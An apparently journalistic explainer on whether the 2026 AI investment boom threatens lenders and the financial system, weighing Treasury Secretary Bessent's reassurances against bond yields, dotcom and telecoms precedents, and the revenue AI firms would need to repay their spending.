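Most of the autumn's headlines were about share prices, which are a poor guide to whether lenders will be repaid. Shareholders own what is left after lenders are paid, so a share can lose half its value because investors expect smaller profits, even if nobody doubts that the company will pay its debts. The fall in Meta's share price on 22 October looks like an example. Investors doubted that its spending would be profitable, or feared that new shares would dilute theirs, but the company had $82 billion in reserve and was not close to missing an interest payment.

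Lenders gain nothing if profits turn out larger than expected, so they care mainly about default. A 15% yield gives a rough idea of how likely they think default is. Suppose an investor could earn 5% on government bonds and would recover $40 of every $100 lent to a company that defaulted. Lending to the company for a year at 15% would then return the same on average as the bonds if the chance of default were about 13%. Investors also want a reward for taking risk, so the default rate they expected from CoreWeave was probably lower, but it was still far higher than for an ordinary borrower.

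The average junk bond yielded 8.41% on 14 October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). That was the highest average in 18 months, but much of it reflected the high yield on government bonds. Junk bonds yielded a little over 3 percentage points more than government bonds. In late 2008, when lenders were refusing to deal with almost anyone, the gap went above 20 points.

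In October 2026, bond investors were very worried about CoreWeave but only slightly more worried than usual about risky companies in general. This fits what Bessent told the conference better than the fall in technology shares does. But these yields cover only traded bonds, not the private loans that fund many data centres.

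## What else has Bessent said about the risks of the AI boom?

Since at least October 2025, Bessent has defended the AI boom with much the same argument, that the spending will make Americans more productive, as computers and the internet did in the 1990s. His remarks about how companies pay for it have varied more. He expressed concern about private lenders in February 2026 and tried to change how AI companies borrow that summer, but by late October he saw no problem with AI financing.

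### The 1990s as a forecast

At a Washington forum on 15 October 2025, the CNBC presenter Sara Eisen asked Bessent whether AI was getting into bubble territory. According to The Singju Post's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on America’s Investment Boom and Economic Outlook* (2025), he replied that he had taught the history of booms and busts, and suggested that this one might be in its "third inning" (a baseball game has nine). His guess concerns how much spending is still to come and leaves open whether it will be profitable.

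He was more definite about productivity. Silicon Valley investors and company executives had told him that AI would really start to raise it in the first half of 2026. On 25 November 2025 he returned to CNBC and forecast a "1990s scenario" of rapid growth without inflation, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bessent Predicts ‘1990s Scenario’*.

In an interview with CNBC (2026) the following June, Bessent credited Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1990s, with seeing that new technology would let the economy grow quickly without pushing up prices. He recalled one interest rate rise, in 1997, but left out the six between June 1999 and May 2000, around the peak of the internet boom.

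On 31 August 2026, ten months after the Washington forum, he told CNBC that AI was creating a productivity boom that would probably bring inflation down, "whether it's in three or six months". This forecast was about prices, so it does not strictly contradict the earlier one, and the war with Iran had pushed up oil prices in the meantime, but he was still predicting a benefit that was months away.

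In a remark at the forum that got less attention, Bessent cited a Financial Times estimate that looser regulation might have given banks room for $2.5 trillion of extra lending, and said much of it could go into the investment boom. He presented the extra lending purely as a benefit. A bank allowed to hold $8 of its own capital against every $100 of loans, instead of $10, can lend more, but a loss of 8% on those loans would then wipe out that capital.

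### Concern about private lenders

Bessent said "We are concerned" on 20 February 2026, when asked about the growth of Blue Owl and other private credit firms. Blue Owl, which also invests in AI data centres, had just sold $1.4 billion of loans from three of its funds. It had ended quarterly withdrawals from the oldest fund and would instead repay investors as the fund earned money or sold assets. Awesome Capital's *Bessent says Treasury is keeping a close eye* (2026), a repost of a Yahoo Finance article, puts the private credit industry at $1.8 trillion.

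Blue Owl had sold the loans for 99.7% of their value, which an analyst at the investment bank Oppenheimer took as proof that private lenders were valuing their loans realistically. But one reported buyer was Kuvare, an insurance-focused asset manager that Blue Owl had acquired in 2024, so the price is weaker evidence than one agreed entirely with outside buyers.

Bessent's concern was mainly for small savers. If anything was rotten, he said, "it is not going to be handed to the individual investors". The issue was current because an order from President Trump the previous summer had made it easier for private credit to enter Americans' retirement accounts. This worry is narrower than systemic risk, which may explain the headline of a report from the same week, InsuranceNewsNet's *Bessent defends corporate spending on AI and dismisses concerns about private credit* (2026). In that report,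 he argued that companies as large as Microsoft could afford the cost of AI and that investment booms usually lead to more jobs.

By the start of June he was saying more broadly that none of the Treasury's work showed a "systemic problem" in private credit, according to AllMind AI's *Bessent on private credit*, a short item from an investor news service. He used the same phrase about AI in October. The item contains no figures, so readers can't tell from it which loans the Treasury had examined or how large a loss it had assumed.

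### Payment systems and China

Bessent has been much more willing to warn about hackers using AI. In April 2026 he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the chief executives of the most important banks to discuss Mythos, an Anthropic model. Soon afterwards Bessent said on television that Americans should worry about AI-driven attacks on their bank accounts, according to Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*.

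The banks' fears about payments centre on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve system that banks use for large, immediate transfers. Mueller reports that it carried more than $283 trillion in the first three months of 2026, which works out at about $4.6 trillion per working day. Private alternatives exist but could not handle all of that.

On the day of an outage, a bank might be expecting $5 billion in the morning that it needs for payments it has promised that afternoon. If the money doesn't arrive, the bank misses those payments even though it is solvent, and the banks waiting for them are short too.

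Bessent acted on this threat by helping to shape an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models and put the Treasury in charge of a new cyber clearinghouse. This makes his calm about AI investment slightly more informative, because he clearly doesn't reassure people about everything to do with AI. But a Treasury Secretary risks little by warning about hackers. Such a warning may lead banks to improve their defences, whereas a warning about their borrowers may lead them to stop lending.

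The danger he has stressed most is losing to China. "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," he said at a Wall Street Journal event in the spring, according to the Star-Telegram's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. In a speech to the Economic Club of New York on 23 June, he described AI policy as a difficult calculation between innovation and safety, with the aim of keeping the American lead, according to the US Treasury's *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent at The Economic Club* (2026).

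He argued on CNBC the next morning that AI models are starting to help train their successors, so a country that gets ahead and keeps going becomes very hard to catch. Anyone who believes this will worry more about building too few data centres than too many. Bessent therefore probably tolerates the spending partly for reasons of national strategy, which don't assure lenders that they will be repaid.

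### Advice to borrow for five years

In the summer of 2026, Bessent criticized AI companies' borrowing out of concern for the government's own borrowing costs. He suggested that technology companies' finance chiefs sell fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones, of about five years. Daily News' *US Treasury Secretary Bessent Criticizes AI Giants over Data Center Communication* reports that he cited a $25 billion bond sale by Alphabet, Google's parent company, which he thought had helped push up the yields the Treasury has to pay. In the same remarks, he gave the industry a "D-" for its dealings with the communities around its data centres, where residents were angry about electricity bills.

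The advice would ease competition for the Treasury's long-term bonds, but it would expose the companies to a new risk. A company that sells 30-year bonds fixes its interest rate for 30 years. If it sells five-year bonds instead, it has to borrow again five times over the same period, at whatever rate lenders then demand. Alphabet could manage this easily, but a neocloud might not, since its main weakness is already the need to refinance.

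A good counterargument is that AI chips become outdated within several years, so a 30-year loan to buy them will still be outstanding long after the chips are scrap. Five-year debt better fits the life of the equipment.

In a Bank of America survey that the Council on Foreign Relations podcast cites, almost 40% of fund managers named AI spending by hyperscalers as the most likely source of a panic in the debt market.

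Members of both parties pressed Bessent about AI when he testified to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September (Williams, 2026, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*). He again raised China, saying that Chinese companies were distilling closed American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers, and that the United States needed more open-source AI to compete (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). His call for more open-source AI is in tension with his confidence in the industry's finances, because models that anyone can download free make it harder for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to charge high prices, and much of the data-centre debt depends on what those companies can pay.

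A week later, Bessent refused to let the government act as a "liability shield" for AI companies and ruled out a bailout, according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026).

### The October interviews

On 3 October, in a week when the ten-year Treasury yield had touched its highest level since 2002, Bessent rejected claims of an AI bubble. According to Wallstreetcn, he argued that Microsoft, Google and Meta were investing heavily and that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were gaining substantial revenue as a result. Growing revenue shows that customers want a product, but not that the product makes money. Pets.com's sales were also growing while it sold much of its merchandise for less than it had paid.

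Bessent spoke most fully about AI debt in another CNBC interview on 28 October, a week after the private conference. According to Wallstreetcn and Cailian Press, when the interviewer asked about AI-related bonds with yields above 10%, he said that the Treasury was monitoring all of this and that he did not consider it a problem at all, because neoclouds were only a small part of the AI industry. He added that companies were still raising money and completing deals, and he saw Meta's decision to sell shares as a sign that the market could correct itself.

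Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor at the Federal Reserve, sounded more cautious than Bessent that day. He said the AI boom was not immune to higher borrowing costs, according to *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s warning to AI investors* (Estrada, 2026). Both men could be right, since expensive loans can slow construction without endangering any bank.

### Is a small part small enough?

Bessent gave no figure for the neoclouds' share, but spending figures lend his claim some support. CoreWeave's planned capital expenditure for 2026 is about 6% of the $650 billion projected total for AI that Fortune reported in March. The other neoclouds would add to that, though most are far smaller.

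The size of a group of borrowers limits how much their lenders can lose directly, but it doesn't determine whether the lenders can bear the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that neoclouds owe $200 billion, all of them fail, and lenders recover half, losing $100 billion. If the loss falls on pension funds and other investors with $5 trillion of their own money, they lose 2% and carry on. If it falls on a few credit funds that have $50 billion of their own and borrowed the rest from banks, the funds are wiped out and the banks lose the other $50 billion.

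Subprime mortgages were also a small part of the market in 2007, about one US home loan in seven, which makes the comparison uncomfortable. Bessent's answer on 28 October would have been much stronger if he had named the neoclouds' main lenders and said how much those lenders had themselves borrowed.

Other companies also depend on the neoclouds. If several neoclouds failed together, their creditors might sell the chips, which would lower the prices of used chips and rented computing power. Loans that healthier companies had secured with similar chips would then be riskier. The damage might stop there, because hyperscalers short of computing power could buy the failed companies' data centres cheaply and keep them running. That is roughly the consolidation Musk predicted, and it would hurt the neoclouds' owners and lenders but be fairly harmless to everyone else.

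A small failure can also make lenders worry about larger borrowers. Fortune reports that when First Brands, a car-parts maker with heavy private debts, went bankrupt in 2025, Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan warned of "cockroaches", meaning that anyone who sees one should expect more. Private loans are especially prone to such worries because they have no daily market price.

Completed deals are only weak evidence against such a scare. Rejected loans seldom make the news, so lending can look healthy while smaller companies run out of money. Meta's share sale is also a poor guide to whether those companies can raise capital. A neocloud whose share price has fallen 25% has to issue a third more shares to raise the same amount, if it can find buyers.

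The Treasury may know who the lenders are. Bessent says it monitors AI financing, and he may have seen figures that justify his confidence. But he hasn't published any, and NOTUS has reported on an internal Treasury draft that expressed considerably more concern.

In November, Bessent's public warnings were about the Federal Reserve. On 28 October he had said that another interest rate rise would not necessarily be a mistake. *Bessent Warns the Fed Could Be Making a "Policy Mistake"* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by 24 November he was warning that the Fed could make a "policy mistake" if it tightened too far, one of three such warnings from the Treasury in ten days. The Fed was due to decide on 9 December, and the decision mattered more to the neoclouds that needed to refinance than to most borrowers.

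## Is the AI boom different from the dotcom bubble?

Bessent chose an easy comparison when he said that the AI boom was not Pets.com, which lost money on the goods it sold even before it paid for advertising. Microsoft alone made a profit of more than $100 billion in the year to June 2025. But small online shops caused only part of the damage after 2000. Investors also lost heavily on profitable companies whose shares had become far too expensive, and on telecoms companies that had borrowed to build networks before anyone needed them. Some of today's AI companies are much more like these two groups than like Pets.com.

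### The life of Pets.com

Pets.com opened in February 1999 and announced its closure less than two years later. Amazon was an early backer and still owned about 30% at the end. The company's advertisements, which starred a sock puppet, cost more than $20 million and made it famous.

Pets.com's *Form 10-Q* (2000), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, shows sales rising and losses shrinking:

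| Quarter | Sales | Cost of goods sold | Marketing and sales costs | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 1999 | $5.2 million | $11.6 million | $30.7 million | $42.4 million |
| January–March 2000 | $7.7 million | $12.5 million | $28.9 million | $39.1 million |
| April–June 2000 | $8.8 million | $10.5 million | $17.1 million | $24.1 million |

At the end of 1999, the goods Pets.com sold cost it $2.24 for every dollar of sales. By the following spring that had fallen to $1.20, but the company was still far from profitable and needed new money to keep going.

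Pets.com raised about $75 million after fees when it went public in February 2000 at $11 a share. At the end of June it had $37 million in cash, and its operations had used $55 million in the previous six months. At that pace the money would last about four months. Executives looked for a buyer or a new investor, but of some 50 candidates fewer than eight would visit (Richtmyer 2000, *Pets.com at its tail end*). On 7 November the company announced it was closing and laid off about 255 of its 320 employees. The shares, which had once reached $14, ended the day at 22 cents (Los Angeles Times, *Pets.com Rolls Over, Prepares to Shut Down*).

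Shareholders bore almost all of the loss. At the end of June, Pets.com owed less than $11 million, mostly in unpaid bills, and had more than three times that in cash. Amazon had already accounted for the loss on its stake and expected no material effect from the closure.

Chewy later built a large business selling pet supplies online, so the idea was not foolish. In *Why Anthropic’s Public Debut Could Be a Reality Check*, Ansari (2026) raises a similar possibility about AI, that it could transform the world while investors pay too much for its promise.

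### How bad was the dotcom crash?

The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 and had fallen 78% by October 2002. It then had to rise about 355% to recover, and it did not close above its old record until April 2015, even without adjusting for inflation.

The wider economy did much better. The recession lasted from March to November 2001, according to the *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement October 21, 2003* (2003) from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private body that dates US recessions. Output fell so little that the St. Louis Fed's *Was the Recent Economic Downturn a Recession?* (2002) discussed whether the downturn counted as one. The crash alone may not have been enough to cause a recession, since NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement November 26, 2001* (2001) said that without the attacks of 11 September the decline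 might have been too mild to qualify. Jobs recovered more slowly, and unemployment kept rising until the middle of 2003.

By late November 2026, some technology shares had fallen as far as they did in 2000. In *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, Mackintosh (2026) compared how far seven companies listed in both years had fallen from their highs. Intel had lost 64%, against 60% in 2000, Oracle 60% against 37%, and Nvidia 48% against 62%. The seven companies' losses averaged 51% in 2026 and 52% in 2000.

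The likeness is weaker for the market as a whole. The Nasdaq ended 2000 about 51% below its peak. On 2 December 2026 it closed at 24,689, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), which was 10.5% below its record close of 6 October. Mackintosh's list is mostly chip and hardware makers, whereas several of the companies that dominate the Nasdaq have large businesses outside AI. Nvidia's fall also had causes specific to the company. In *The AI Bubble*, Baker (2026) cites its sales of chips to what he describes as Chinese front companies, and Xinhua reports anger in Congress.

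In dollars, though, the losses were already enormous. Baker puts the fall in Nvidia's market value at more than $2.5 trillion in under two months, about 6,000 times Pets.com's peak value. Mackintosh notes that there had been no recession so far, a large difference from the dotcom crash. But that recession began a year into the crash, so in November 2026 it was too early to take much comfort from the lack of one.

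### Are shares as expensive as they were in 2000?

On broad measures, US shares in 2026 were about as expensive as at the dotcom peak, or more so.

| Measure | Dotcom boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the S&P 500 relative to ten years' average earnings | About 44 (December 1999) | 41.4 (July 2026) |
| Value of all US shares relative to a year's GDP | Roughly 140% (2000) | About 215% (July 2026) |
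| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | About 27% (2000) | About 40% (late 2025) |
| Households' shareholdings relative to a year's disposable income | 180% (2000) | About 250% (October 2025) |
| Yearly investment in the new technology relative to GDP | About 1% (telecoms, 1996–2001) | About 2% (AI, 2026) |

The 2026 figures for earnings and market value come from The Spectator Australia's *The coming AI bust* (2026), an opinion piece that describes a crash as almost certain. The figure for AI investment is the $650 billion that Fortune reported in March divided by US GDP of nearly $33 trillion. It is a little too high because the companies spend some of that money abroad.

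The earnings measure in the table is the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, or CAPE. An ordinary price-to-earnings ratio divides a share's price by one year's profit per share. The CAPE divides the price by the average of the past ten years' profits per share, adjusted for inflation, so that one unusually good or bad year does not distort it. Because that average includes older, smaller profits, fast-growing companies look expensive. If a company's shares cost $240 and it earns $10 a share today but has averaged $6 over the decade, its ordinary ratio is 24 and its CAPE is 40. The CAPE is also little use for timing the market. It has been above its long-run median of about 16 for most of the past 30 years, and anyone who stayed out of the market for that reason missed very large gains.

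Market value relative to GDP has a similar weakness, because large US companies now earn much of their profit abroad and US GDP excludes most of that profit.

Technology shares were much cheaper relative to profits than in 2000. The Nasdaq's price-to-earnings ratio reached about 200 at the dotcom peak. By September 2026, US technology companies' earnings were growing so fast that their valuations had fallen even as share prices rose, according to *The bigger risk may be an earnings bubble* (O’Mahony, 2026). A year earlier, Adam Slater of the consultancy Oxford Economics had also judged valuations less stretched than in 2000. He averaged several benchmarks and estimated that technology shares could fall by about 25%, a third of what the Nasdaq lost after 2000, according to *America is ‘flirting with recession’ if tech investment slows* (Pringle, 2025).

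Slater was less comfortable with the household figure in the table. Americans now hold so many more shares relative to their incomes that a 36% fall across all shares would cost them as large a part of a year's income as a 50% fall would have in 2000.

Bessent is right that the leading companies have real profits, but so did Cisco in the dotcom bubble. Cisco made the equipment that directs internet traffic, and in March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world, at more than $500 billion, or roughly 200 times its profit for that financial year. It had real customers and working products, yet its shares lost over 80% of their value. They did not regain their old high until December 2025, by which time Cisco's yearly profit had almost quadrupled.

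### Profits that depend on the boom

A low price-to-earnings ratio is reassuring only if the earnings last. Suppose a chip maker earns $10 a share and its shares cost $300, a ratio of 30. If its customers stop building data centres and its profit drops to $4 a share, investors who will still pay 30 times earnings will pay only $120. The shares lose 60% of their value even though nobody paid an unusual multiple for them. This is the "earnings bubble" that O'Mahony's headline warns of.

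Standard accounting rules make AI profits look better while spending is growing. A chip maker that sells $60 billion of chips records all the revenue at once. If the buyer expects to use the chips for six years, it records a cost of only $10 billion a year. If orders stop after the first year, the seller's revenue disappears immediately, while the buyer's costs continue for another five years.

Kiplinger's *Are We in an AI Earnings Bubble?* also raises circular financing, in which a supplier gives its customers the money to buy its products. For example, if a chip maker invests $10 billion in a neocloud, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make, the chip maker reports a $7 billion profit before tax. Its cash has fallen by $3 billion, and it now owns a stake in the neocloud. That stake is a good investment if the neocloud prospers, but if the neocloud fails and the stake becomes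 worthless, the chip maker has lost $3 billion overall despite the profit it reported.

Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the AI industry, describes Nvidia in *Game over, man?* as the "bank" that financed the boom, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company was expected to rein in such financing deals. During the telecoms boom, the network equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent customers billions of dollars to buy their products, and had to write off much of the money when those customers went bankrupt. Pets.com made a similar, smaller deal, in which a Disney affiliate took shares in exchange for about $11 million of advertising on the ABC television network.

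It is hard to know how much of the AI industry's profit comes from circular deals. Most of Nvidia's sales were probably not circular, because its largest customers, the hyperscalers, have mostly paid with money from their own businesses. But those sales still depend on the hyperscalers' willingness to keep spending.

### The telecoms companies

In the five years after a 1996 law opened up the US telecoms market, companies invested more than $500 billion, mostly borrowed, in fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. They expected extraordinary growth. WorldCom, a long-distance telephone company that also owned one of the largest internet networks, helped spread the belief that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a rate that would multiply it by about 2,000 in three years. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year, which would multiply it by eight over the same period.

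Engineers had learned to send far more data through each fibre, which further reduced the need for new cable. By most estimates, less than a tenth of US long-distance fibre carried any traffic in 2002. Prices collapsed. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion. Bond investors in the failed companies recovered little more than a fifth of their money.

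Among today's companies, the neoclouds come closest to this pattern. Baker adds Oracle, the smallest of the hyperscalers, because unlike the rest it has no other hugely profitable business to pay for its data centres. By late November, Oracle's bonds had yields typical of junk bonds, and its shares had lost 48% since the start of the year.

Unlike the telecoms companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta could cancel their building plans and still have very profitable businesses. Baker had argued that they might come out of a crash without serious harm, but he admits that a 10.3% fall in Google's shares in a single week weakened that argument. The fall weakens it for Google's shareholders but not for its lenders. Meta's negative free cash flow brings it slightly closer to the position the telecoms companies were in, though it is still far from it.

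AI companies can also see more demand ahead than the fibre companies could. CoreWeave's signed contracts were worth about ten times its expected revenue for 2026, whereas much of the fibre was laid without a customer. But the contracts will only bring in that money if the customers can pay, and telecoms companies had also sold capacity to each other under long agreements that became worthless when the buyers failed. The companies do not routinely publish how heavily customers use their AI chips, so outsiders can't easily compare that use with the unused fibre of 2002.

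If companies turn out to have built too many data centres, less of the investment will survive than after the dotcom bubble. The fibre left unused then was still good years later, when video streaming created demand for it. AI chips will be out of date after that long, although the buildings and their power connections should keep some value.

The sums are also larger. The Spectator Australia cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI companies would sell $570 billion of bonds in 2026, more than telecoms companies invested in five years. The US economy is now about three times as large in dollar terms, but the forecast borrowing is still a larger share of GDP than telecoms investment was in an average year of that boom. Some of the AI companies could repay their debts easily.

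### What founders' stakes show

Bessent also argued that the smartest people in the world keep 99% of their wealth in these companies. Founders know their businesses better than outsiders do and would have good reason to sell if they expected a collapse, so their stakes are some evidence that they don't expect one.

The same argument would have applied to Pets.com, whose largest shareholder, Amazon, knew more about selling things online than almost any other company. Bernard Ebbers, who built WorldCom, borrowed over $400 million from the company to avoid selling his shares, and he lost nearly everything. A court later convicted him of fraud, so a large stake does not guarantee honest accounts either. Other telecoms insiders did sell in time, including Gary Winnick, the founder of Global Crossing, who sold about $750 million of shares before it failed.

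A founder also faces a different risk from an investor who buys today. If a founder's $100 million stake rises tenfold to $1 billion and then falls by 80%, the founder still has $200 million, double the original stake. Someone who bought at the top has lost 80% of their investment. SpaceX shares, for example, began trading on 12 June 2026, reached $225, and had fallen below their listing price of $135 by the middle of July. Buyers at the high had lost 40% in about a month, while Musk, who founded the company in 2002, was still far ahead.

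This also explains much of the 99%. A holding that rises a hundredfold becomes nearly all of a person's wealth, even if they never decided to concentrate it there. Selling would mean a tax bill and often a loss of control, and insiders usually can't sell for several months after a flotation. Keeping old shares is therefore weaker evidence of confidence than buying new ones at today's price.

Share sales and purchases would be a better test than the size of a stake. Senior executives and large shareholders of listed US companies generally have to report their trades within two business days, so Bessent could have supported his claim with public records. The test has limits, because executives often schedule sales months ahead and it doesn't cover companies that are not yet listed.

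### Why the comparison is a poor guide to systemic risk

Share prices can fall a long way even if investors have made no mistake. *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (Randall, 2026) reports research which found that a correction in AI shares could be severe whether today's valuations are rational or speculative. For example, if a share has an even chance of being worth $200 or $40, a fair price today is $120. If the lower value proves right, the price falls by two-thirds even though there was no bubble. Lenders who accepted the share as security at $120 would be as badly off as if a bubble had burst.

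Large profits make it less likely that the leading companies will lose 98% of their value, as Pets.com did. But a boom full of companies like Pets.com would be fairly safe for the financial system, because Pets.com had hardly any lenders to hurt. The AI boom is more worrying because it involves far larger companies and much more debt. Even a repeat of the telecoms bankruptcies would not necessarily be a systemic problem, since banks kept lending through those.

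A boom can also be very different from the dotcom bubble and still end worse. The Wall Street banks of 2007 had long histories and large profits, and their leaders were heavily invested in them. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns, owned shares in the bank worth about $1 billion at their peak and sold them for $61 million in March 2008.

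## Could AI earn enough to repay the spending?

AI could earn enough to repay what companies are spending on it, but its sales in 2026 were still far too small. Bessent expects productivity gains to justify the spending. Even if he is right, investors could still lose money, as many did with the internet.

### From a useful tool to a repaid investment

Investors get their money back only if AI makes its users more productive, the users pay for it, and the seller earns enough after running costs, for long enough, to cover the cost of the hardware.

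Suppose an AI tool lets an accountant who costs a firm $100,000 a year do 10% more work, worth $10,000. The firm pays $3,000 a year for the tool. The seller spends $1,500 of that on electricity, staff and support, which leaves $1,500 for hardware. The hardware cost $5,000 and lasts five years, so it loses $1,000 of its value each year. Investors also want an 8% return, or $400 in the first year. Together these come to $1,400, which leaves the seller $100 that year.

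Suppose a rival offers an equally good tool for $1,600, and the seller has to match it. The accountant is as productive as before, and her firm keeps $8,400 of the gain instead of $7,000. But the seller has only $100 a year left to cover $1,400. It will probably keep selling at that price, because it has already bought the hardware and $100 is better than nothing. This is why prices can stay low for years in an industry that has built too much.

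Customers usually get most of the benefit of a new technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations as profit beyond a normal return. A normal return would repay AI investors but would not justify the highest share prices.

### What $750 billion of spending requires

In a June speech, Bessent praised the largest technology companies for investing $750 billion in AI in 2026, according to NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report*. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) puts the total spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft forecast in October at between $720 billion and $740 billion. Some of that goes on ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses, but the total leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and the neoclouds, so $750 billion is a reasonable round number.

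If everything the money buys lasts five years, it loses $150 billion of value a year (depreciation). An 8% return adds $60 billion in the first year, so the owners need $210 billion after running costs. If running costs take half of every dollar of sales, customers have to pay about $420 billion that year. By the fifth year this falls to $324 billion, because investors earn a return only on money they have not yet got back. These figures treat AI companies and data-centre owners as one seller, so that money passing between them isn't counted twice.

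The table gives the first-year revenue needed under other assumptions. The margin is the share of sales left after running costs but before depreciation.

| Life of the equipment | 30% margin | 50% margin | 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $1,033 billion | $620 billion | $443 billion |
| Five years | $700 billion | $420 billion | $300 billion |
| Eight years | $513 billion | $308 billion | $220 billion |

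The margin matters most over these ranges. A drop from 70% to 30% multiplies the revenue needed by 2.3, while cutting the life from eight years to three roughly doubles it. The return investors require matters much less. With a five-year life and a 50% margin, raising it from 5% to 11% increases the revenue needed from $375 billion to $465 billion. A price war, by lowering margins, would therefore raise the revenue needed by more than the rise in interest rates that worried investors in the autumn.

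A 50% margin is plausible for a successful AI company. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Its other operating expenses were about $5 billion, or 43% of revenue. Part of the computing bill also pays for electricity and the data-centre owners' staff, so the share of revenue left for hardware was probably near half.

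The $420 billion pays for only one year's construction. If companies spend $750 billion every year and replace the equipment after five years, they will eventually be paying for five years' worth of equipment at once. They would then need about $1.9 trillion of revenue a year, more than 5% of US GDP, although their customers are all over the world.

### How long AI chips last

The investment bank Jefferies put the useful life of an AI chip at three to four years, compared with roughly 25 for fibre-optic cable, according to ANI's *AI Investment Bubble Could Trigger US Economic Vulnerability, Warns Jefferies* (2026). The companies buying the chips assume longer lives in their accounts. In 2025 Alphabet was writing off its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon had just shortened the life of some of its equipment from six years to five because AI was changing so quickly.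 Writing off $750 billion of equipment over six years instead of three lowers the yearly cost from $250 billion to $125 billion. This raises reported profits for the first three years without changing when the chips become obsolete.

Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost. If $600 billion goes on equipment that lasts four years and $150 billion on buildings that last twenty, the revenue needed at a 50% margin is about $435 billion, close to the five-year figure.

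Most chips still work when their owners retire them. Suppose an old chip rents for $1 an hour and costs 40 cents an hour to run. If newer, more efficient chips push the rental price down to 35 cents, the owner will switch the old one off.

Computing power was scarce in the autumn of 2026, which helped old chips keep earning revenue. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5 billion in three months on short-term computing deals, at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts. While demand is this strong, assuming that chips last eight years doesn't look absurd. A glut would both shorten the life of chips and cut sellers' margins, so the likely bad case is the top left corner of the table, where the revenue needed is over $1 trillion.

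### What AI companies earn

OpenAI and Anthropic had very different results in the autumn.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, July–September | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, July–September | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | About $50 billion (end of November) | About $81 billion (end of October) |

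*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) gives OpenAI's revenue and adjusted loss. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports a larger loss. Adjusted results usually exclude stock-based pay, which may explain much of the difference. On either measure, OpenAI spent more than $2 for every dollar of revenue.

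Annualised revenue scales a recent period's sales up to a full year. It is not a forecast, and for a growing company it is higher than the sales of the past twelve months. Anthropic annualises 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely moved in two months and was about 20% below the company's internal target, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. With a reported $130 billion on its balance sheet, it could continue at that pace for almost three years.

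Anthropic's revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier. Its third-quarter loss came mainly from the expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Excluding that charge and pay in shares, its profit was 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the previous quarter. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. Most of that loss is an accounting effect, because Anthropic had issued debt that converts into its shares, and the recorded liability for that debt grew as the company's value rose.

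Anthropic has also promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and some of the contracts require payment even if it doesn't use the capacity. About $71 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, and another $381 billion, or about $117 billion a year, by the end of 2030. To keep earning about $2 for every dollar it spends on computing, as it did in the second quarter, Anthropic will need revenue of around $240 billion a year, three times its October rate. Its investors were counting on still more growth. Before Anthropic made its prospectus public, the data firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that a valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Anthropic went public in November at about $1.5 trillion.

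Together, the two companies were selling at a rate of about $131 billion a year, less than a third of the $420 billion in the calculation. Some of that money also has to pay for chips that data-centre owners bought in 2024 and 2025.

The hyperscalers can cover part of the gap from their own businesses. Amazon's cloud division had revenue of about $129 billion in 2025 and Google's had about $59 billion, while Microsoft's Azure took in more than $75 billion in the year to June 2025. Google and Meta together sold nearly $500 billion of advertising in 2025. These businesses have kept growing. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong cloud growth at both companies in October.

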